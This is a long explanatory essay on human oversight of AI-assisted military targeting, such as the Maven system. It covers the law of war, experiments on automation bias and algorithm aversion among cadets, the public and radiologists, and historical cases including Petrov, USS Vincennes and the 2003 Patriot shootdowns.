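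Maven's recommendation tool compares the available aircraft and missiles. CSIS mentions time to strike, distance and fuel among its criteria, and Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds the type of munition and the position of friendly troops. Neither lists expected civilian deaths as a criterion, although Maven's map shows civilian populations. If these public descriptions are complete, a targeteer has to notice that the second-fastest option carries a smaller warhead, or that waiting until a nearby bakery closes would have no military downside.

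A military lawyer asks whether the suggested target is lawful, whether the rules of engagement allow the strike and whether the expected harm is excessive. The lawyer advises the commander, who decides whether to strike. Since the lawyer usually works from facts that others have gathered, the most useful question may be a factual one, such as when the target was photographed.

The commander can approve the strike, postpone it, ask for a different weapon or cancel it. In *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an information operations officer, writes that Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority on targets and acceptable risk.

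### What officials say about the final decision

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target. A Pentagon official said in a statement to Bloomberg, carried by NDTV, that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

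No public evidence contradicts the narrow claim that people approve Maven's strikes, but people approved the Minab strike too. The statements establish who gives the order, but not how long that person had, what was on the screen or who else had looked. "Critical" is also undefined. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. One of CNN's sources, in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

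The technical gap between a detection and a shot is already small. Sandboxx reports that Maven sent fire orders directly to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test. Most of what separates a detection from a shot is the series of checks before approval. In a US Army War College Press monograph, Deveraux (2026) similarly argues that policy on autonomous weapons should define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process instead of fixating on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on.

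### Distinction, precaution and proportionality

The law of war imposes three duties on whoever plans or orders the strike. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets them out. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties.

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. The launcher is a military object if it really is a launcher and belongs to the enemy, but the bakery is not. Under the protocol, an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

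*Precaution* means taking feasible steps to avoid mistakes and reduce harm. Planners must verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts change. This duty applies to the process as well as the result. United Nations investigators concluded that in Minab the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" its target, according to the Los Angeles Times. What counts as feasible depends partly on the tools available, so a military that can cross-check thousands of records in seconds may find it harder to excuse failing to do so.

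Even when the target is lawful, *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule can allow an attack that is expected to kill civilians, but a target's value does not justify unlimited civilian deaths.

### Why a score cannot settle proportionality

A programmer might try to write the test as a formula:

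Score = military advantage − (weight × expected civilian deaths)

The system would recommend any strike that scored above zero. If the launcher has an advantage of 10 and the noon strike is expected to cause 3 deaths, a weight of 3 per death gives a score of 1 (10 − 3 × 3), and the system recommends the strike. Raising the weight to 4 lowers the score to −2, so the system no longer recommends it. No treaty sets the weight, so the recommendation would depend on a number that an official chose months earlier for every target of that kind.

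The military advantage of a strike has no natural unit either, and it changes with the commander's plan. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a crowded port matters much more than destroying one whose crew has run out of missiles, though the two may look identical on video. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, without addressing whether more strikes bring success. Feldstein was talking about the whole war, which is broader than the legal test, but in both cases a commander has to judge what a strike is for.

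An average also leaves out information that matters. A certain loss of 3 lives and a 10% chance of 30 deaths both come to 3 expected deaths, but in the second case the commander might wait ten minutes to see whether the crowd arrives. A strike that passes the formula may still be unlawful if an equally effective one at three in the morning would kill fewer people, because precaution requires comparing the options.

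Commanders must weigh lives against military advantage, and the weight they give each can shift with exhaustion or anger. A written formula would apply the same weights each time, and lawyers could inspect it. These are good reasons to calculate expected harm and to compare a commander's decisions over time. They do not justify letting the formula decide, because the usual legal test is what a reasonable commander would conclude from the information available, and much of that information never enters the formula.

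### What people can still do that the software cannot

Defenders of human control most often cite people's ability to read intent. A 2019 strike in Syria illustrates why that ability matters, and that having a person involved does not guarantee it. While US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died and the third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people misjudged why it was there.

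People can also notice that a scene does not fit any of the available categories. If a farmer's tractor is towing a launcher away, "launcher" is still the right label, but an analyst would wonder whether the crew had abandoned it. A recognition network can assign only the labels its designers gave it. A system with more kinds of data might detect that the scene is unusual, but only if somebody had designed it to check for this.

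People can also have the power to ask for more information before acting. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship reread the report first, which took no special knowledge of nuclear cargo, and they had enough standing to halt an operation already under way.

People can also seek a second opinion. In the earlier launcher example, one careful reviewer raised precision to about 90%. A second, equally careful reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's would raise it to about 99%. Requiring both to approve would miss more targets, with about 81 launchers approved, down from 85 or 86. If the second reviewer just agrees with the first, precision stays at 90% even though the commander has two approvals.

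Finally, people can refuse. Soldiers have a duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order, and an analyst or a pilot can object to a strike for a reason that nobody foresaw. Designers can program software to block strikes, for example around every recorded hospital, but the block works only in the situations they anticipated.

### A Ranger officer's wrong order

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgement by describing a time it failed. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.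 Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

The people he consulted gave matching reports, but the snipers and the gunners may well have been looking at the same movement, and the intercepts had led everyone to expect an enemy. Three matching reports, whether from soldiers or sensors, are weaker evidence than they seem if they share an assumption.

Ramos accepts that software might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He still wants a person to make the lethal decision in close ground combat, but concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter. He writes that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use behaviour and social cues to infer which it is, while a computer compares pixels with learned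 patterns.

Ramos's example of the child shows that the task is hard, but not that people do it well. His own order is evidence that trained people with good equipment can misread movement on a hillside. The essay's claim that AI "structurally cannot replace" a human in close combat therefore goes further than his experience supports, especially as a forecast. His experience better supports using software that challenges a tired officer, and having an officer who must answer for the result. Ramos reported his decision to a superior within moments, and no machine could have taken over his responsibility for it.

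### How good are the people?

Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers get frightened and tired. They may also defer to rank. A junior analyst who doubts a target has to contradict a superior who wants it struck, perhaps in front of the whole staff.

*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, shifts the argument from accuracy to who decides to kill. It argues that people have held this role and that handing it to a machine changes the character of war, even if the machine does not "decide" as a human would. Better recognition scores do not answer that objection. Heller's point does count against a more common claim, that a human check makes strikes accurate simply because a human performs it.

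Some experts want machines to check people's work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a split between those who see AI as a way to reduce civilian deaths and those who say it cannot replace professional judgement. Several targeting specialists told Bloomberg that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the error behind the Minab strike, since an internet search could have revealed the school. A person familiar with Palantir's new checks told the Los Angeles Times that they have already caught some anomalies.

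This is a promising use because boredom and career concerns don't affect a program's search through thousands of records. The danger is that people will stop searching themselves. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that, before the Minab strike, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said afterwards that the company was not responsible for identifying flaws in the intelligence. The software now flags some of these flaws, which makes the expectation more reasonable but also makes people more tempted to rely on the software. Fecteau similarly worries that people will keep the final say but validate the model's logic without challenging it.

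A cross-check is most useful when the person records a judgement before seeing the machine's. The two judgements are then closer to independent, and a disagreement gives the staff a reason to stop.

### Which strengths need time and colleagues

An experienced analyst may sense in a second that a picture looks wrong, but finding out why takes longer because someone has to request another drone pass or track down whoever wrote the original report. Judging intent usually requires watching behaviour over time. Estimating civilian harm requires a specialist and recent information about the site, and a lawyer needs both assessments before giving useful advice. If a commander cuts the review to a few seconds, people can still refuse the strike, but they don't have time to find most of the reasons for refusing.

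Having fewer colleagues can do similar damage even when there is plenty of time. An analyst working alone cannot get a second opinion, and a lone objector is easier to overrule. Palantir's chief architect for Maven has said that 20 people now do work that once took 2,000 intelligence officers. Much of the old work was copying data between systems, which is no loss, but some of those officers could also have pointed out that a photograph looked old.

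Automation could in principle give the remaining staff more time to think. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. Katrina Manson, who wrote the book on Maven, is less sure and told GZERO Media (2026) that the ability to verify and cross-check is quietly eroding. The preparations for the Iran war support her view. Maven did in minutes much of the list-making that used to take hours, but commanders used the time saved for more targets, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the White House's demand for an overwhelming first assault compressed the time for finalising targets.

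The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* warns that in Ukraine, a human in the loop can remain in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* concludes that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed, and urges allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay human. To be of much use, such an agreement would have to protect the earlier checks, and the staff and time they need, as well as the final approval. Without those checks, a commander can still refuse the strike beside the bakery but has no way of learning about the families in the storeroom.

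## Experiments on whether people check the machine or follow it

Even with enough time and colleagues, a reviewer can accept a machine's label without checking it, or reject a correct label out of distrust. Psychologists have studied both habits since at least the early 1990s, mostly among pilots and doctors. Experiments with soldiers are newer, and their results conflict.

### Two opposite mistakes

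*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, as when an analyst approves a strike on a bakery van because the software labelled it a launcher. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt came, as when an analyst overlooks a playground because the map shows no school there. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

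In a 1992 experiment, pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and some had an automated checklist with instructions to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of that group did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses such cases to distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they look and defer to the machine anyway. A clearer display or an extra minute may help people who have not looked, but it does less when they have seen the evidence and still trust the machine more.

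Experts also sometimes abandon their own judgment for a machine's. In a study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI help. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, they dropped their own view for the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and worsened it 38 times. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

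People can get worse at checking software when the software gets better. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking takes effort and seldom finds an error when the machine is nearly always right.

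Suppose, for illustration, that software makes 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and a wary reviewer catches 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. An upgrade then cuts the wrong nominations to 20. Because only one nomination in fifty is now wrong, the reviewer grows careless and catches just two, so 18 get through. The software makes a fifth as many errors, but almost as many reach the commander. Real reviewers may not become that careless, but testing the software alone would not show whether they had.

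### Nine thousand people and a silhouette

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on the subject, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, they did ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

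After most answers, participants received advice from a supposed teammate and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers created eight conditions by randomly varying whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

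Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the rate was about 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

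The curve is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because half of the advice was right, and switching was correct in those cases. The top of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants got both quiz questions about AI fully right. The results for participants who had done badly during practice are more telling. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches that changed the result turned a wrong answer into a right one, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. The participants with the most background seem to have been better at choosing when to switch.

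Background in AI wasn't randomly assigned, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, so the experiment can't establish that background causes this pattern. If it does, a short briefing could leave an analyst more credulous than no briefing.

The type of adviser also mattered. Participants followed a well-tested human analyst most often. But when the adviser was still in testing, they followed the algorithm more often than the human, apparently because they gave unfinished software more benefit of the doubt than a trainee.

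### West Point cadets and the public

Soldiers might be more prone to automation bias than civilians because delegating is an advantage in fast-moving battles, or less prone because they train for decisions that can kill. Kahn and colleagues, including Horowitz, tested this in May 2025 by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

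| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, human or AI | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with any AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

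Elsewhere the paper gives lower switching rates, 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, and does not explain why they differ from the 14% and 23%. In both pairs, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

The figures on AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the picture against a guide. The fourth row is the most useful for judging a reviewer because it leaves out rounds in which the advice was right. Wrong AI advice misled cadets about one time in twelve and members of the public nearly one time in five. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

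Kahn and colleagues label the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but the counts do not support this. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and the design gave AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524, which is close to the 516 in the table. The advice would have been right in about half of those, or about 258. If 229 of these count as rejections, they must include many rounds in which cadets kept their answer because the advice agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

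### How much credit the cadets' training deserves

The cadets were much better at the task, which could explain a good part of the difference. The public scored 52% during practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and it seems harsh to call that a bias. A cadet who can recognise the aircraft has more reason to keep their own answer.

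There are two reasons to doubt that skill explains the whole gap between the cadets and the public. First, the gap remained when the statistical model behind the fourth row held practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI constant, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Second, wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right, so the cadets, who were more accurate, had more chances to be misled. If both groups had been as accurate in the test as in practice, cadets would have given up a right answer about 11% of the time (8.3 ÷ 0.77) and the public about 35% of the time (18.2 ÷ 0.52). These figures are rough because the test rounds were harder than practice, but they suggest that the cadets resisted bad advice better.

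It is less clear why they did so. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but a person's reaction to AI advice may well depend on it, as the nine-country results suggest. The groups also differed in nationality, and 28% of the cadets were women, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues therefore say they cannot prove that training made the difference. A better test would randomly assign some soldiers to the training and compare them with others who had not yet taken it.

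Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is fair because the description was all the cadets had to go on. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description did not predict which advice was good. An officer who reacts the same way to real software depends on someone having tested it honestly and in conditions like those the officer faces.

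The survey also left out much of what makes reviewing nominations hard. Nobody's life was at stake, and no superior was waiting for a strike. The advice was wrong half the time, whereas good software can err so rarely that people stop looking for errors. Every participant committed to an answer before seeing the advice, while a Maven user sees the box already drawn around the vehicle. The design could not detect errors of omission, because participants who got no advice could not revise their answers. Most of these differences make 8.3% more likely to be too low than too high for a tired analyst working through a long list.

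### When soldiers discount the machine

A larger study with military participants found aversion to the machine instead. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments in which Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. The experiments had 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. Shereshevsky adds that the gap was widest when many civilians were at risk and that the study found no automation bias.

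Approval rates show which source soldiers trust, but not whether they can tell a good nomination from a bad one. A soldier who discounts every AI nomination equally will stop some wrong strikes and some right ones. The result is aversion in the strict sense only if the software was at least as reliable as the officers. Shereshevsky also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

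In an Australian experiment, AI labels made no detectable difference to soldiers' decisions about whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 trainee officers control a remote gun on a screen. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera approached friendly troops, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI labels on the objects, some had wrong labels and some had none. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

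*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports another pair of simulations, in which people decided whether to kill and a robot gave random advice. People trusted the robot too much, and its advice cut their accuracy by about 20%. The most likely reason this differs from the Australian result is how sure people were of what they had seen. The trainees trusted what they saw. In the robot simulations, people whose first identification was wrong felt less confident and reversed it more readily. If this is right, a reviewer will tend to ignore the software when the video is clear and rely on it when the picture is blurred, which is also when the software is more likely to be wrong.

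People in those simulations were also less willing to reverse their identification of a civilian ally than of an enemy, so bad advice to hold fire persuaded them more often than bad advice to kill. This is reassuring about the risk to civilians, provided the reviewer first recognised them as civilians.

Motivation and expertise probably explain some of the remaining disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts doing work that resembled their own jobs. Military reviewers are closer to the experts, although an analyst assigned to a new region may be less expert there.

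Researchers have also asked serving personnel what would make them trust AI. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, Modern War Institute, 2024) reports a survey in which US service members questioned the merits of fighting alongside AI in a hypothetical war with a major power. The survey varied nine attributes of the technology to separate the influence of each. Trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and the oversight of its use. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a similar method with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to study trust in AI that informs strategic decisions.

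Designers can learn from these surveys what officers want from a system, but the surveys are poor evidence of how officers will behave when reviewing its output. In the comparison between cadets and the public, participants' stated trust in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

### When the software beats most of its users

The aircraft experiments paired people with an adviser that was right half the time. Armed forces hope to buy much more accurate advisers, and radiology offers a test of that case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, based on the X-ray alone, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history,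 including symptoms and laboratory results.

Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, and by that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their diagnoses did not improve on average. Confident predictions that disease was absent helped them, but uncertain predictions did harm, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average error by 4%.

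The researchers traced the problem to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. Their model can be written in simplified form as:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d equal to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so b was smaller than d. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

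Suppose, using invented numbers, that a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. The AI's score would triple those odds if it were independent evidence. But the AI has detected the same shadow, so its score should raise the odds only by a factor of 1.2, to 3.6 to 1, or a 78% probability. A radiologist who gives the score half weight (b = 0.5) but treats it as independent multiplies the odds by the square root of 3, or about 1.7. That gives 5.2 to 1, or 84%, so the radiologist is overconfident despite underrating the AI.

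For an analyst reviewing nominations, information from a radio intercept or a regional specialist might serve the same purpose as clinical history. The experiment therefore supports human review most strongly when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. However, the five specialists had also seen the clinical history, which may have favoured radiologists who had it.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For targeting, this is a good argument for having an analyst judge some nominations without seeing the machine's label, but a much weaker one for letting software approve strikes. The calculation weighs diagnostic errors against the cost of doctors' time, and approving a strike also requires judging whether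 the harm to civilians would be excessive. Hospitals can also ask five specialists to establish what an X-ray shows, but after a strike it may be impossible to find out what a burnt-out truck was carrying.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Holding people accountable for the result is one of the better-supported ways to reduce their errors when they work with a machine. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues review, people made fewer errors of commission and omission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding them accountable for a different part of the job, a tracking task, did not reduce these errors. An army that holds analysts accountable for how many nominations they clear should therefore not expect them to become more careful about each one.

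Money and a briefing helped the radiologists less. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the results. All of them had first read about the AI's performance, studied 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test, but they still combined its predictions badly with their own judgment. Longer practice with feedback on each case might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

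Explanations have mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, more detail about the information behind a recommendation closed the gap between human and AI sources, and *Black Box Warfare* also reports more thoughtful evaluation. Other studies in Jovchevski and colleagues' review found that explanations did not reliably stop people accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more. In one, an explanation of why the machine might err increased participants' trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Designers should therefore test explanations on wrong nominations as well as right ones, because an explanation that raises approval of both equally makes the software more persuasive without helping people tell the two apart.

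Small changes in wording may also affect how much people trust the software. In a target-labelling task in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants showed the most distrust when the software reported what it "thinks" a target is, and less when it reported having "marked" the target. The researchers suggest that people ask why when they read the first wording but take the second at face value. They did not test the wording separately from the other differences between the conditions, though doing so would take little effort.

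People may not regain independent judgement when the software is switched off. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who classified images with help from a biased AI kept making the same kinds of errors as the AI after the help stopped. A unit that plans to fall back on manual review when its system fails would need analysts who regularly practise without it.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend qualification standards that require people to show they understand a system's limits before using it. They contrast this with Tesla's response to drivers who trusted its driver-assistance software too much. In a 2023 recall of two million cars, Tesla added more prominent warnings through a software update but required no training. A few months later, US regulators opened a new investigation that covered the update.

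Jovchevski and colleagues propose software tools that deliberately make the user stop and think. A "reflection machine" would prompt the user to explain why a recommendation makes sense or what else could explain the data. A "defeater" would warn that the output may be unreliable in this case and require the user to consult other evidence. Either could have led someone to ask when a target was last photographed. But they recommend these tools only for tasks without severe time pressure, because stopping to think takes time.

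## Human decisions in combat: five cases

In combat, unlike in an experiment, a wrong decision can kill people, and the right answer may emerge only from an inquiry, if there is one. Official bodies have published findings on two of the five cases, USS Vincennes and the Patriot shootings. The record on Stanislav Petrov and on Israel's Lavender system consists mostly of interviews and press reports. Sources on the school in Minab include a United Nations report and leaks from an American investigation that the Pentagon has withheld.

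### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and rated the warning as highly reliable. Then it reported four more launches. Relations with Washington were already dangerous because three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

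Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He told the journalist David Hoffman in 1999 that he had decided after about five minutes, with a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other. A missile from the American Midwest would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so any time Petrov spent deciding left the leadership less time to respond.

Petrov had few people to ask. Colleagues who watched the satellite's pictures directly could not see a missile, but they might have missed one in that light. Ground radars could settle the question only some minutes later, once any real missiles had risen above the horizon. He reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would launch hundreds of missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. The earlier arithmetic on missile launchers supports his reasoning, because real attacks are even rarer than launchers.

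Petrov's judgment could still have been wrong. An attacker who wanted to destroy Soviet command posts first might have sent only a few missiles. Petrov later said he thought the odds were about even.

Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His report went up to the General Staff, and the country's leaders would have had to decide whether to retaliate. They might well have waited for radar confirmation. The popular claim that he personally prevented a nuclear war therefore goes further than the evidence, but he did stop a false alarm from reaching frightened leaders as a confirmed attack.

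The Soviet military investigated in secret and traced the warnings to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov said his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log. The story became public only in the 1990s, and most of it comes from Petrov and his former commander.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers that track aircraft and guide missiles. In one mode, Aegis fires by itself at anything that meets preset criteria unless a sailor stops it, but in this case officers decided to fire.

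Later summaries differ on what Aegis displayed. Kahn and colleagues, in the paper that also covers Tesla's recall, write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had the ship's data tapes, which support the claim about climbing better than the claim about identification. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a type of transponder code that civilian aircraft use. But military aircraft can transmit that type too, and Aegis did not label the aircraft an airliner, so sailors had to work out its identity themselves.

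Shortly before the ship fired, the captain's staff wrongly told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them at about 7,800 feet. The tapes showed the aircraft at about 12,000 feet.

The equipment made both mistakes easier. The crew began to believe the aircraft was an F-14 when an operator reported a military code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. Fogarty thought the operator had most likely left the interrogation equipment trained on the airport at Bandar Abbas, which the Iranian air force shared, and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The large screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to read a number on a small display and compare it with the previous one while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning hard. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft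 was climbing or descending.

The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. Crowe estimated that the captain, Will Rogers, had three minutes and forty seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. Rogers could consult a room full of specialists, and one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. A sailor looked for the flight in a timetable but didn't find it; the flight had taken off 27 minutes late. A nearby American frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain had judged that the aircraft was not a threat, but that judgement didn't change what happened aboard the Vincennes.

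Rogers had the authority to fire in self-defence. He also told the regional naval commander what he intended, and the commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive.

Fogarty concluded that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. They had some reason to expect one, because intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The inquiry, in which the Navy was investigating itself, found that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had been told and recommended no discipline for him. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, which the Navy had not told the public in 1988.

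Rogers believed colleagues who had misread the altitude and were confident partly because the ship's own equipment had picked up a stray signal. He never looked at a correct altitude and rejected it, so the common description of a crew overriding a machine that was right is misleading. The Navy's habits did not prevent the error either. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy trains its sailors to distrust automatic identification and assigns several of them to identify each radar track, even when the system could do it alone.

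### Patriot batteries and allied aircraft, 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system offers much the same settings as Aegis, from manual identification to automatic firing that an operator can halt, but the Army ran it very differently. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have so little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it.

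During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March 2003 with a crew of two. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path matched the stored criteria for one. The battery's identification equipment queried the aircraft and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. According to the British defence ministry's board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed them to do without asking anyone.

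The crew could not easily have asked anyway, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of who was flying nearby. The board found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about spotting false alarms. It also judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But the crew thought a missile was coming at their radar, so waiting would have looked reckless to them.

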